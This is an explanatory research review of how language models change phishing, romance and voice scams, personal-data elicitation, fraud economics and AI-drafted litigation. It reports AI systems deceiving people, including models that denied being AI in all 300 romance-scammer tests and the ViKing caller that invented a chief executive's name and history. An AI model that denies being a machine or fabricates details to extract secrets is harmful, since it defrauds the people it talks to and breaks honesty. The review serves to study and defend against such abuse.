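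People said they would open the link in 31.9 percent of emails at the lowest level of personalization, about 36 percent at the two middle levels and 43.0 percent at the highest. Only the highest level differed clearly from the lowest. Average ratings of how convincing the emails were rose from 56.6 to 64.3 out of 100. Among people who would not have clicked, the share who would have reported the email fell from 37 to 28 percent, and more would have deleted it instead. That helps an attacker who has written to several people at one company, because the others are less likely to be warned.

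Most of the gain at the highest level seems to have come from mentioning the colleague. In 300 of the 358 emails at that level, the apparent sender mentioned the colleague by name, and people said they would open the link in 47.3 percent of those emails. The published percentages imply about 21 percent for the other 58, which is lower than for emails that mentioned only the workplace. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers didn't assign these versions at random and 58 emails is a small sample.

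Extra details can make a phishing email less convincing. In participants' explanations, a third of the 329 remarks about personal details were negative, usually because a detail was wrong or vague. One participant who doesn't write lesson plans received a message about them. Others pointed out that a colleague would have called or used the office chat program, and 58 of the 62 remarks about the use of email were negative. Tipton would probably trust a message about a project she really shares with a colleague, unless they always discuss it by phone.

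The participants stated what they would do, knew that every email was fake phishing, and had supplied the facts themselves. An attacker would first have to find the colleague and the project. The percentages therefore don't indicate click rates in a real inbox, but the comparison between levels is still informative.

Ratings by outsiders are even weaker evidence. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues asked 70 people to judge either their generated emails or real phishing emails from a database of reported attacks. On a five-point scale of suspicion, the generated emails averaged 2.75 and the real phishing emails 4.44. The raters also found the generated emails slightly less suspicious than genuine office emails. But the raters were not the targets, so they couldn't tell if a detail was wrong. The real phishing emails were also an easy standard to beat, because somebody had already recognised them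 as phishing.

### From a click to a loss

In both field experiments, the link led to a harmless page with a survey or training material. To steal a password, an attacker would also need the recipient to type it into a fake login page. The attacker would then have to get past any second check, such as a code sent to a phone, and find something worth taking in the account.

Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how often a click brings in money, so they based their profit model on sales rates from ordinary online marketing, between 0.6 and 7.9 percent. At those rates, the 330 clicks in Braunschweig would have produced between 2 and 26 paying victims. But an attacker who wants to get inside an organization may need only one stolen staff account.

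In the Braunschweig trial, someone who clicked a password-reset email would expect to enter a password, while someone who followed a link to a conference programme would not, and might grow suspicious when the page asked for one. In a small survey after the trial, people who had clicked a model-personalized email gave curiosity as a much stronger motive than avoiding trouble. An email with a 4 percent click rate could therefore yield more passwords than one with a 10 percent rate.

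Francia and colleagues' participants were also wary of what a message asked them to do. Of their 161 remarks about this, 123 were negative, and requests for passwords or sensitive documents were a common reason for distrust. Personalization may give an email less of an advantage once it makes such a request, or it may give it more, because someone who believes an invitation has less reason to doubt its registration form.

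## Scams conducted by chat and by voice

A phishing email gives a fraudster one chance. If Tipton grows suspicious when the conference website asks for her work password, she closes the page and the attempt is over. A fraudster who is chatting with her can explain the request, or drop it and try again the next week. But he also has to earn her trust, remember what she has told him, answer her doubts and choose the right moment to ask.

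Romance-baiting scams depend on all four. The scammer befriends or courts a stranger by text message for weeks or months, then steers the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment.

### Who does what in a scam compound

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* is based on interviews with 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia between 2022 and 2025, most of them survivors of trafficking. The insiders described three stages of a scam. Workers first message large numbers of strangers to find out who has money and who is lonely. They then chat with the promising ones every day to win their trust. Finally, they hand each victim over to senior staff, who take the victim's money. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff worked on the first two stages.

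Language models already help with those stages. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that ChatGPT was part of their daily work. Workers used it to polish and translate their messages and to draft replies from a victim's pasted chat history, but they decided what to send. Some compounds were testing whether this let one worker run several chats at once. No insider reported a model building trust entirely on its own. The main reason they gave was that forced labour still cost less than the model.

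The insiders agreed that the last stage stays with the most skilled people, because a mistake there wastes weeks of work. A scam also needs social media profiles, a website and someone to launder the money. Workers set up the profiles with purchased identities costing $70 to $100, and one survivor said that a copy of an investment website cost a little over $200. The 87 percent is therefore the share of one division's staff whose work a model might take over. A lone fraudster with the same model can chat fluently in languages he doesn't speak, but he still has to find the accounts, the website and the launderer.

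### A week of chat with a model or a person

The same researchers ran a week-long chat trial to test whether a model could do the trust-building stage alone. Of the 36 volunteers, four took part in a pilot and ten withdrew, leaving 22. Each exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, one human and one artificial, for at least 15 minutes a day per partner, believing that both were people. The artificial partner was an agent running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training in scammers' tactics.

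An ordinary chatbot would have given itself away by replying instantly and never writing first. The agent delayed its replies, kept a summary of each day's chat, and wrote again after a long silence unless the volunteer had signed off. The researchers wrote its agenda for each day and scheduled its request for day seven, so the experiment did not test whether a model can judge when to make the request.

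Volunteers trusted the model more than the person and sent it 70 to 80 percent of their messages. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. About ten of them (46 percent) did so for the model and about four (18 percent) for the person. If all four also installed the model's app, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3 percent of the time, but if even one of them did not, the figure would be at least 7 percent. The requests also differed, with the model recommending a productivity app and the human partners a puzzle game.

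The trust result is firmer, though it may reflect a difference in effort more than in skill. The agent was attentive all day, and one volunteer called its company "almost addictive". The human partners were university staff doing a work assignment. Real scammers have months of practice and work under threat of violence, so they might do better than the staff did.

When the researchers revealed that one partner was a model, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it. The researchers attribute this to hindsight, which can make people feel that they knew all along. But hindsight wouldn't help them identify the right partner, so the chats must have contained recognisable signs of a machine. The volunteers had explained such signs away during the week. For example, when the agent forgot someone's name, it apologised for being forgetful and the chat continued.

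A larger experiment suggests one reason why people warm to a model. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 students in Germany spent about 15 minutes answering set questions and reading an unseen partner's answers. The researchers had collected those answers beforehand, some from people and some from PaLM 2, an older Google model. After personal questions, students who thought their partner was human rated their closeness at 4.48 out of 9 if a model had written the answers and 3.85 if a person had. After small talk, answers written by a person scored higher, but the difference could be due to chance.

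The model's answers revealed more about feelings and relationships than the people's did. Because the model was inventing the life it described, it could include any amount of personal detail, and a scammer can do the same. But the comparison covers six people and six invented characters, and none of the answers responded to anything the student had written.

### Chatbots that draw out personal information

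A conversation can also yield facts for a profile or a later fraud. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to chat with one of 12 chatbots. Taking part took about 20 minutes. The chatbots ran on three open-weight models released by 2024. Some chatted normally, and the others asked for personal details in one of three ways: through direct requests, after doing something useful for the user, or while offering sympathy and stories about other people.

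The direct, useful and sympathetic approaches all got more information than ordinary chat. The first two collected significantly more details than the sympathetic one, although the paper's abstract calls the sympathetic approach the most effective. People saw less risk in the sympathetic chatbots and lied to them less. The researchers confirmed 40 cases of people giving false details, 33 of them to the direct or useful chatbots and four to the sympathetic ones. A fraudster who needs a correct date of birth may therefore prefer the sympathetic approach, even though it collects fewer details.

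The researchers also tried a plain web form, which offered people a more personalized chat in return for their details. Only 24 percent entered anything, whereas over 90 percent of those who talked to the chatbots designed to collect personal details disclosed some. Most of what they disclosed was not very sensitive, such as age, hobbies and country. Everyone knew they were talking to a chatbot, so these results don't depend on people mistaking it for a human.

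### Automated phone calls

Voice phishing, or vishing, adds time pressure because the target has to answer at once. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) describes ViKing, a system built from commercial services. One service transcribes what the target says, GPT-4 Turbo writes a reply, and another service speaks it.

The 240 participants played a secretary at an invented company and had a sheet of facts about it, some confidential. Each took three calls without knowing that the callers were machines. Two calls were harmless, and in the third the caller tried to get the chief executive's direct number or the secretary's social security number or password. The attacks lasted just under two minutes on average, and 124 of the 240 succeeded (52 percent). The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 60 and gave each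 successive group a more explicit warning. The success figures here are the totals minus the failed attacks that the researchers list.

| What participants were told | Phone number | Social security number | Password | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To act professionally | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 77% |
| To keep sensitive information from unknown callers | 17 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 58% |
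| The same, with examples | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 38% |
| That callers had deceived the company before | 6 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 33% |

The examples made the most difference for the phone number, probably because many participants had not thought of it as a secret.

ViKing answered doubts readily. When a participant asked whether it knew the chief executive, it made up a name and a history of meetings, and the participant ended the call. Its weaknesses were mostly in timing, such as pausing before it spoke and interrupting people who were spelling out a password. The researchers found that longer calls succeeded less often, and suggest that the extra time gives targets more chances to notice the deception. However, ViKing hung up once it had the information, which would make successful calls shorter anyway.

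No human caller tried the same attacks, so we can't tell from the 52 percent whether the model is better or worse than a con artist. The secrets were also fictitious, and the participants' job was to help callers. The experiment does show that in 2024 a machine could complete a deceptive phone call for about 39 cents. In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, Fang (2024) likewise found that voice agents with simple tools could carry out the steps of common scams in real time.

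Voice agents have since led long conversations with people who had something at stake. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between them. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, and AI-led interviews produced 12 percent more job offers. The trial shows that a voice agent can ask questions and follow up on the answers at scale, although job applicants have more reason to cooperate than people asked for a password by a stranger.

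### What the voice adds

Voice cloning copies a particular person's voice from recordings, and a language model generates the words. A fraudster can use either without the other. He can speak his own words in the cloned voice of Tipton's brother and exploit trust that would otherwise take years to build. With a language model but no clone, he can make thousands of calls at once, but the targets won't recognize the voice.

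ViKing used stock voices, so its results reflect the model and ordinary speech synthesis, not voice cloning. Participants who found the voice more realistic were somewhat more likely to disclose the information (correlation about 0.2), but some may have rated it as more realistic because it had just fooled them.

Stock synthetic voices can already pass for human in short recordings. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 people 16 scam-call openings, each 10 to 15 seconds long. Human speakers recorded half of them, and a commercial speech program generated the other half from the same scripts. Listeners identified the source correctly only 37.5 percent of the time. The researchers conclude that listeners could not tell the two apart, but guessing would give a score of about 50 percent, so the listeners seem to have heard a difference and misinterpreted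 it. The human speakers read out scripted "ums", which may have sounded less natural than the machine. The study used only two synthetic voices and two human ones, so the result may not hold for others.

The most human-sounding voice may not be the best one for a caller to use. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026), one group of listeners judged which of two voices sounded more like a real person, and another group chose which they would rather talk to. The two rankings differed.

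Evidence on cloned voices is more anecdotal. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026) draws on interviews with blind and partially sighted people about proving their identity. One participant described scams that used AI-generated voices to report fake family emergencies to older people she knew. Her account can't show whether a model or a person chose the words.

### When people know it is a machine

*FEND* (2026), a study of automated calls, reports that EU and Californian law require automated callers to identify themselves. The EU requirement has applied since 2 August 2026 (*Selling in the Wild*, 2026). Fraudsters will ignore it, and commercial models may not stop them. In 2025, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic denied being AI in all 300 tests in which they played a romance scammer.

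Experiments have produced mixed results on how much it helps to tell people they are dealing with an AI. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2019 trial in which AI callers sold loan renewals as well as proficient human callers did. When the AI callers disclosed at the start that they were AI, their success rate fell by 80 percent. But in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot with a prominent AI label shifted people's attitudes by 13.1 points, practically the same as without the label. The shift fell to 6.3 points only when the label also disclosed the chatbot's persuasive aim and how it had been instructed. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) similarly found that labels gave shoppers little protection from a chatbot promoting particular products.

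The most likely explanation is that disclosure works mainly by ending conversations early. People can hang up on a sales call from a machine, but paid study participants stay and read the arguments. Consistent with this, students in Kleinert and colleagues' study who believed their partner was an AI wrote shorter answers and felt less close to it. Their closeness still rose by about one point on the nine-point scale, compared with 1.2 points for those who believed it was human.

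People sometimes comply even after recognising that a caller is a machine. After learning that ViKing was one, 82 percent of its participants said they had realised this immediately or after a few exchanges. They must include at least 81 of the 124 who gave up the information. Some may have realised only during a later call, or claimed to have known when they had not. Others may have seen nothing odd in a company using an automated caller, so telling them truthfully that the caller was automated would have changed little.

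### What experimenters cannot ethically measure

Researchers are not allowed to take people's savings, seek out the lonely or let an attachment grow for months. The romance experiment allowed only platonic chat, screened out volunteers in severe distress and stopped after a week. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending money to a stranger. These limits distort the results in different directions. Real scammers select vulnerable people and have more time, which should make them more successful. But their targets can stop replying on the first day, whereas the volunteers had agreed to chat daily. The experiment therefore can't show how many strangers would stop replying to a model at the start.

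Voice cloning is even harder to study. Separating its effect from the language model's would require four kinds of call, combining a familiar or unfamiliar voice with words from a person or a model. The familiar voice would have to sound like someone the participant loves who is in trouble.

Trusting a chat partner does not necessarily lead people to part with money. Kleinert and colleagues had planned to measure trust with a game played for small sums, but nearly half the students handed over the maximum, so the game could not be used to compare trust in different partners. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to donate. Talking to an AI or human adviser made no detectable difference to the amount, although the AI suggested a specific sum about twice as often as the human advisers did. This result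 may not apply to scams, because a fraudster would push harder than an adviser.

Lawful businesses can test how well AI persuades people when real money is at stake. Choi and colleagues studied a Chinese lender that randomly assigned some overdue borrowers to AI callers for the first few days and others to human callers throughout. The share of borrowers who promised to pay in the first call they answered was 21 percentage points lower with AI callers, and borrowers were also less likely to keep promises made to the AI. By the fifth day, the AI had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount. Human callers then took over the AI's cases, and by day 30 the gap had shrunk to 0.8 percentage points.

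The compounds' practice of handing victims to senior staff makes sense if a person is still better at getting the money. But the lender's automated callers, which worked between 2021 and 2023, had limitations that a current model does not. They followed fixed scripts, sorted every reply into one of seven categories and spoke in an obviously synthetic voice.

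## How cheaper attempts change the profit from fraud

A method that persuades fewer people can still earn more if each attempt is cheap enough. On average, an attempt at fraud pays when

p × L > c

Here p is the probability that the attempt ends in a loss for the target, L is the size of the loss, and c is the cost of the attempt. Herley (2016) points out in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that c has to include the cost of finding the victim and turning stolen access into money.

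The Braunschweig trial measured click rates of 3.9 percent for generic emails, 10.0 percent for emails personalized by models and 24.2 percent for emails personalized by a person. The assumptions used here to convert these rates into profit are only illustrative. One click in 200 leads to a $1,000 loss, so a click is worth $5 on average. A human-written email costs $10 of labor, a model-written one costs $0.03, and a generic one costs practically nothing.

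| Email | Click rate | Average takings | Cost | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 3.9% | $0.20 | about $0 | $0.20 |
| Personalized by a model | 10.0% | $0.50 | $0.03 | $0.47 |
| Personalized by a person | 24.2% | $1.21 | $10.00 | −$8.79 |

The most persuasive email loses money and the model's email earns the most, but this ranking depends on the assumption that a human-written email costs $10. The human writer in Czybik and colleagues' trial took seven minutes per email, so $10 implies a wage of about $86 an hour. At $2.25 an hour, roughly the global average, seven minutes would cost 26 cents and the human-written email would earn $0.95, twice as much as the model's. This assumes that a worker paid $2.25 an hour writes as well as the senior researcher who wrote the trial's emails. The worker would also finish only eight or nine emails an hour, while the Braunschweig system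 produced about 80 an hour on one graphics processor.

When a click is worth more than about $70, the human-written email earns more than the model's, even if its labor costs $10. An attacker who wants one finance director's account therefore still has a reason to pay a skilled writer.

### Heiding and colleagues' estimate

Heiding and colleagues made a fuller calculation from their trial with 101 volunteers. They estimated the profit from each hour of human work:

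profit per hour = (m × p × q − k) ÷ t − w

A successful attack brings in m, which is $136 by an industry estimate. The click rate is p, and the conversion rate, q, is the share of clicks that bring in money. The values used for q are 0.6, 2.35 and 7.9 percent, which come from online marketing. The cost per email, k, is one cent for the sender's web domain, plus four cents if the attacker uses a model. The human time per email, t, is 30 minutes for an expert and one minute for the automated system. The wage the attacker could earn elsewhere, w, is either the US average of $34.55 an hour or the global average of $2.25.

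| Conversion rate | Expert, US wage | AI, US wage | Expert, global wage | AI, global wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | −$33.70 | −$11.20 | −$1.40 | $21.10 |
| 2.35% | −$31.10 | $65.70 | $1.20 | $98.00 |
| 7.9% | −$22.90 | $309.60 | $9.40 | $341.90 |

The paper's headline claim is that automation makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable in large campaigns, but the paper does not show how it got that figure. At the global wage, the ratio of hourly profits is about 82 at the middle conversion rate and 36 at the highest. In the other four cases the expert loses money, so the ratio is meaningless.

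These ratios also compare profit per hour of work rather than per target. At the global wage and the middle conversion rate, the expert earns about $0.60 per target and the automated system earns $1.63, or 2.7 times as much. At the highest conversion rate, the system earns only 1.2 times as much per target. Most of the hourly gain comes from reaching more people.

The table leaves out the cost of building the system, which the researchers put at $16,120, or 260 hours at $62 an hour. At the global wage, an attacker recovers that cost after 2,832 targets at the highest conversion rate, 9,878 at the middle one and 45,860 at the lowest. These figures assume that 54 percent of people click. If only 10 percent click, as in Braunschweig, the attacker needs nearly 70,000 targets at the middle conversion rate and loses about half a cent per email at the lowest.

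Heiding and colleagues also say that automation becomes more profitable than human experts at around 5,000 targets. Their figures imply about 15,500, because at the global wage the system saves only about $1.04 per target. Even that saving may be overstated. The calculation charges 15 minutes of labor for every generic email and 30 minutes for every expert email, although the experts wrote one email for their whole group. A generic email that costs only the one-cent domain fee would earn about 36 cents at the middle conversion rate, and the automated email would earn four or five times as much. The researchers reply, in effect, that one message would not suit a larger and more varied group.

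It is more certain that automation improves the return than by how much. Automation came out ahead at every conversion rate the researchers tried, and it lost money in only one case, because of the minute of human time. Without that minute, an email would cover its running costs if one click in about 1,500 brought in $136. But the researchers warn that the profits may not last once people adapt, and that their calculation leaves out the work of turning a click into money. It also doesn't cover attackers with other aims, such as spies or people who sue to run up an opponent's costs.

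### Why scammers wrote implausible letters

The work that follows a target's first response is central to an older puzzle about why scammers say they are from Nigeria. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, looked at emails that promise a share of a hidden fortune. In one online catalog, 51 percent of these emails mentioned Nigeria and another 34 percent mentioned other West African countries. Many people associate Nigeria with this scam, and scammers who make up the rest of the story could easily name a different country.

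Herley argues that the first email costs almost nothing to send, but every reply starts a long and laborious correspondence. If the person later backs out, the scammer has done that work for nothing. An absurd story puts off people who would back out, so those who do reply are more likely to pay.

He expresses this as a threshold. Let G be the net gain from a person who will pay, C the cost of an attempt on one who won't, and d the share of people who will pay. Pursuing everybody is profitable only when

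d > C ÷ (G + C)

If one person in 100 would pay, the gain from each must be more than 99 times the cost of a failed attempt.

Suppose a scammer spends $20 of labor on each correspondence and receives $2,000 from each victim. A plausible letter gets 1,000 replies, six of them from people who will pay, while an absurd one gets 100 replies, four of them from people who will pay. The plausible letter loses $8,000, because it brings in $12,000 for $20,000 of work, while the absurd one makes a profit of $6,000. If a language model conducts each correspondence for ten cents, the plausible letter makes $11,900 and the absurd one $7,990. In this invented example, the plausible letter is more profitable once a correspondence costs less than about $4.40.

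Actual costs can be lower than ten cents. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, had ten current models act out a scam in which a seller offers free furniture and asks for a delivery fee in advance, either $70 or a first instalment of $35. The same model played both seller and buyer. The 1,200 conversations cost $18.12, or 1.5 cents each and 2.5 cents per conversation that ended in payment. At that price, a scammer who collects $35 breaks even if one conversation in about 2,300 ends in payment.

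The buyers were simulated and instructed to want the furniture, so their willingness to pay is weak evidence of how real people would respond. The cost estimate applies better to real fraud, but only to short scams. Half of the successful conversations ended by the third turn, whereas a romance scam can last for months.

Cheaper conversations also reduce how much a scammer loses in a run of failures. In another of Herley's examples, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, so a scammer has a 37 percent chance of finding no victim in his first 1,000 attempts. If that happens, he can't tell whether to continue or give up, and he has lost $20,000 if each attempt cost $20, or $15 if each cost 1.5 cents.

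Rare victims also become worth looking for. In Herley's model, a hundredfold fall in the cost of an attempt roughly offsets a hundredfold fall in the share of people who would pay. Variety among victims has also protected them. When Herley split the same potential victims into 20 groups that each needed a different attack, the share worth attacking fell from 34 percent to 2 percent. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits (2025)* applies the same reasoning to software. An attack on a program with 10,000 users costs more than a thousandth as much to develop as an attack on one with 10 million, so attackers have mostly ignored small programs. A model that can cheaply adapt an attack to each group weakens that protection.

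In 2016 Herley classed spear phishing as an attack that does not scale, because its cost grows in proportion to the number of targets. The cost still grows this way at three cents per email, but that is too little to deter many attackers. Any limit on their profits must therefore come from something other than the cost of the emails.

### Bottlenecks other than writing

Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers once they discover them, so a stolen bank password does not by itself produce money. Thieves use money mules, people who receive the stolen funds in their own accounts and send them on in an irreversible form. Many mules don't know they are helping a thief. According to Herley, a mule can be used for only one or two transfers, which makes recruiting mules the limiting factor in password theft.

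Suppose a fraudster has ten mules who can each pass on two payments. On the illustrative figures above, one model-written email in 2,000 leads to a loss, so 40,000 emails produce the 20 payments his mules can handle. He would need about 103,000 generic emails to get the same number. Either way he collects $20,000, and better writing doesn't increase that amount until he finds more mules.

This limit is looser when victims send the money themselves, as they do in most scams conducted by chat. In 2023, the three largest banks that own the payment service Zelle reimbursed such victims 12 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for customers whose accounts somebody else had used, according to a US Senate investigation cited in *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026). But the fraudster still needs an account to receive the payment and has to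 reveal it to the victim.

Defenders can use language models as decoys that pose as victims until the scammer tells them where to send the money. The bank can then close the account. *Send to which account? (2025)* evaluated one such system, which talked to real scammers for five months. Satyam and colleagues report that in a deployment with over 2,600 conversations, decoys obtained payment details in about 32 percent of the conversations that had finished.

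Decoys create a new form of Herley's problem, because a scammer who can afford to talk to anyone still has to decide whom to trust with an account number. In Satyam and colleagues' simulation, scamming becomes unprofitable when 55 to 60 percent of the people contacted are decoys. Satyam and colleagues present this threshold as a property of their model, not a forecast. It may well be too low for automated scams, because the simulation assumes that each turn with a decoy costs the scammer a twentieth of a payment. For a $35 payment, that is $1.75 a turn, more than 100 times the cost of a whole conversation in Squire's test.

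A marketplace scam also requires a listing and an account that moderators do not delete. Some scam compounds have paid $70 for an account. If the platform deletes that account after 100 conversations, the account adds 70 cents to the cost of each conversation, over 40 times the cost of the model. Faster deletion would therefore hurt the scammer far more than a higher model price.

Mail delivery looks like a weaker obstacle. Heiding and colleagues estimate that spam filters flag a domain after about 100 emails and that a new domain costs about $1. An attacker would therefore need about 40 domains, or $40, to email the 4,010 Braunschweig employees with public information online. The university's filter would have stopped few of the messages based on their content, since it flagged only one of the 3,949 emails that Czybik and colleagues tested on it. They add that the filter could have caught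 the campaign by its repeated sender names, so an attacker has to keep changing the sender names as well as the text.

Finally, the number of victims is limited. At the illustrative profit of 47 cents an email, writing to all 4,010 of those employees would earn less than $1,900, far below the $16,120 that Heiding and colleagues allow for building a system. To recover that cost, the attacker has to move on to other organizations and compete there with everyone else who has the same tools. Spam is a precedent, since each attempt costs almost nothing. The most detailed study that Herley cites put the worldwide revenue of all spammers at tens of millions of dollars a year.

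## Court filings and official complaints as instruments of abuse

A defendant can't safely ignore a lawsuit the way a target can ignore a fraudster, because a defendant who doesn't respond can lose by default. The court also has to read what each side files. With a language model, a person with no legal training can draft a motion in minutes. The opponent's lawyer can use a model too, but still has to check the facts and citations, advise the client and take responsibility for the reply.

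Someone who sues out of spite doesn't need to make a profit, as a fraudster does, because he wants to make the other person spend money. Suppose a man with a grudge sues Joan Tipton over a debt he has invented. If each motion takes him ten minutes and costs her £300 in legal fees, he can cost her £3,000 in under two hours. He can lose every motion and still get what he wanted, unless the court orders him to pay her costs and he has the money.

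Filing fees are a limited deterrent to someone who uses the courts to harass. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) puts the fee for a US federal civil case at $405, about double the median in state courts. But a plaintiff pays it only once per case, however many motions he files, and courts waive it for people who can't afford it. Complaints to a regulator, a professional body or an employer are usually free, and a language model can quickly rewrite one grievance to suit the rules of each.

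Judges must also read filings by people without lawyers charitably and often overlook technical defects, which takes time. A model can help both the court and the litigant by making an otherwise incoherent filing understandable, as *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out.

### Honest use, mistaken persistence and harassment

A self-represented litigant, called pro se in the United States, conducts a court case without a lawyer. Many have little choice, because Americans have no general right to a lawyer in civil cases. *GenAI Revolutionizing Court Filings*, from the National Center for State Courts, gives the example of an Arkansas homeowner who paid a contractor $25,000 to remodel a bathroom, which he never did. She asks a chatbot for a petition and gets a decent one that needs only minor changes. Without it, she might have dropped the matter.

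A harasser may file a claim he knows is worthless. Other people keep pressing a failed claim because they sincerely believe in it. A model can strengthen that belief through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. A litigant may get a reply that the judge overlooked something, followed by an offer to draft the next motion.

All of these people can produce similar-looking documents, and AI-writing detectors can't tell them apart. A court has to infer each person's purpose from their conduct, such as what they demand and whether they continue after a judge has explained why they lost.

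### The rise in self-represented plaintiffs

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) analysed about 2.8 million US federal civil filings from fiscal years 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, plaintiffs represented themselves in 11.33 percent of cases. The share was 16.94 percent afterwards and 22.30 percent in the last quarter studied. The average number of self-represented cases per quarter rose from 4,152 to 6,423, while the number of cases with lawyers fell by about 3 percent.

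Self-representation increased most in civil rights cases and in a mixed category of claims under other federal statutes. It barely changed in intellectual property cases and became less common in immigration and social security cases.

Shah and Levy found almost the same rise, from about 11 percent to 16.8 percent in fiscal 2025, in a slightly different set of cases. They also counted docket entries, which are the motions, responses, orders and other items that a court records in a case. Total entries per court in the first 180 days of self-represented cases averaged 64 percent more after late 2022 than before, and by the second quarter of 2025 they were 158 percent higher.

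These totals combine two changes, more cases and more activity within each case. The distinction matters because a court with more plaintiffs has a different problem from a court where a few people keep filing. The 64 percent average is not much larger than the 55 percent rise in self-represented filings that Cohen-Sasson counted, so most of it probably comes from additional cases. The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different courts and periods.

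### Detecting AI drafting

Neither study could observe who used a chatbot. Cohen-Sasson therefore examined the text of 12,842 complaints by self-represented litigants in the two categories with the largest increases. His measure combines three features typical of AI prose: sentences of similar length, words that models overuse, and a varied vocabulary. He ranked every complaint on each feature and flagged those whose average rank was above the 75th percentile.

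Some people wrote this way before ChatGPT, so the relevant figure is the increase over the earlier rate. That increase was 13.9 percentage points among freely written complaints and 4.3 points among complaints on standard court forms, which leave less room for a model's prose. All three features also appeared together more often, in 8.3 percent of the freely written complaints, up from 2.1 percent.

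As further support, Cohen-Sasson notes that the flagging rate rose with ChatGPT's user numbers, with a correlation of 0.94. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the comparison covers only 11 quarters and almost anything that grew steadily after 2022 would correlate about as well.

Shah and Levy ran Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, on 1,600 federal complaints. It flagged 1 percent of those from 2023 and 18 percent of those from early 2026. The sample had 200 complaints from each year, according to MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, so with sampling error the 18 percent could be about 13 to 24 percent.

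Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that detectors often flag human writing as AI-generated, especially writing by people whose first language isn't English, and that the accuracy benchmark Shah and Levy cite for Pangram did not cover legal text. Shah and Levy's own results partly answer this, since Pangram wrongly flagged only one of the 800 legal complaints that predate ChatGPT. It could still miss many complaints that a person edited after a model drafted them.

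State courts matter more for the total because they handle over 90 percent of civil litigation. A Stanford University study from November 2026 found signs of AI writing in more than a third of the civil lawsuits filed that year in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties, excluding debt collection. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that the researchers had to calibrate their detection to legal writing, because ordinary detectors handle its vocabulary and stock phrases poorly. The result can't be compared directly with the federal figure of 18 percent, which comes from a different detector and different kinds of cases. The study also measures only how people write lawsuits, so it can't distinguish malicious claims from well-founded ones.

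### Why the timing does not prove the cause

Everyone got access to ChatGPT at the same time, so there is no group of courts or litigants without it to compare against. Another change that began around 2022 could have produced the same rise. Shah and Levy say they do not identify a causal effect, though they find the rise hard to explain without AI.

The critique from Georgetown Law proposes other causes. Filings had been climbing since 2021, household debt was growing, and in 2025 the federal government cut back enforcement of consumer and civil rights law, leaving people to sue for themselves. Some of Cohen-Sasson's numbers support this explanation. The self-represented share was already 13.06 percent in the year before ChatGPT's release, well above the long-run average. His statistical model also found no significant jump at the release, only a steeper slope afterwards, which could reflect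 either the gradual spread of the technology or a gradually worsening economy.

The odds that a plaintiff had no lawyer rose by about 60 percent in the raw data, but by 36 percent after Cohen-Sasson adjusted for the district and the type of case. So part of the increase reflects changes in where people sued and what they sued over.

The argument that debt explains the increase also has weaknesses. People who fall behind on a credit card usually become defendants, whereas Cohen-Sasson counted plaintiffs. And if poverty were causing the increase, the share of self-represented plaintiffs who needed fee waivers should have grown, but it fell from 42.3 to 35.9 percent.

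AI probably explains some of the rise in self-represented filings, but its visible traces account for less than half of the increase. Roughly a third of self-represented filings since ChatGPT's release are beyond what the earlier rate would have produced. In the two categories that Cohen-Sasson examined, only 9.8 percent of complaints, counting court forms, show the added AI style. Even if none of those plaintiffs would have sued without a model, most of the extra cases would remain unexplained. One possible explanation is AI help that leaves no mark on the text, such as advice about which court to use.

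### Outcomes in court

Cohen-Sasson compared the flagged complaints with other freely written complaints from the same period.

| | AI style | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Plaintiff's first appearance in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Won by the plaintiff, of cases with a judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

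The last row rests on 47 judgments in the flagged group, of which plaintiffs won three. The true win rate could be anything from about 2 to 17 percent, so the data are compatible with a large improvement or a large decline. They don't establish that AI does not help people win, although the row is often summarised that way. Cohen-Sasson draws the same cautious conclusion. Settlements don't count as wins, though they can be a good result for a plaintiff.

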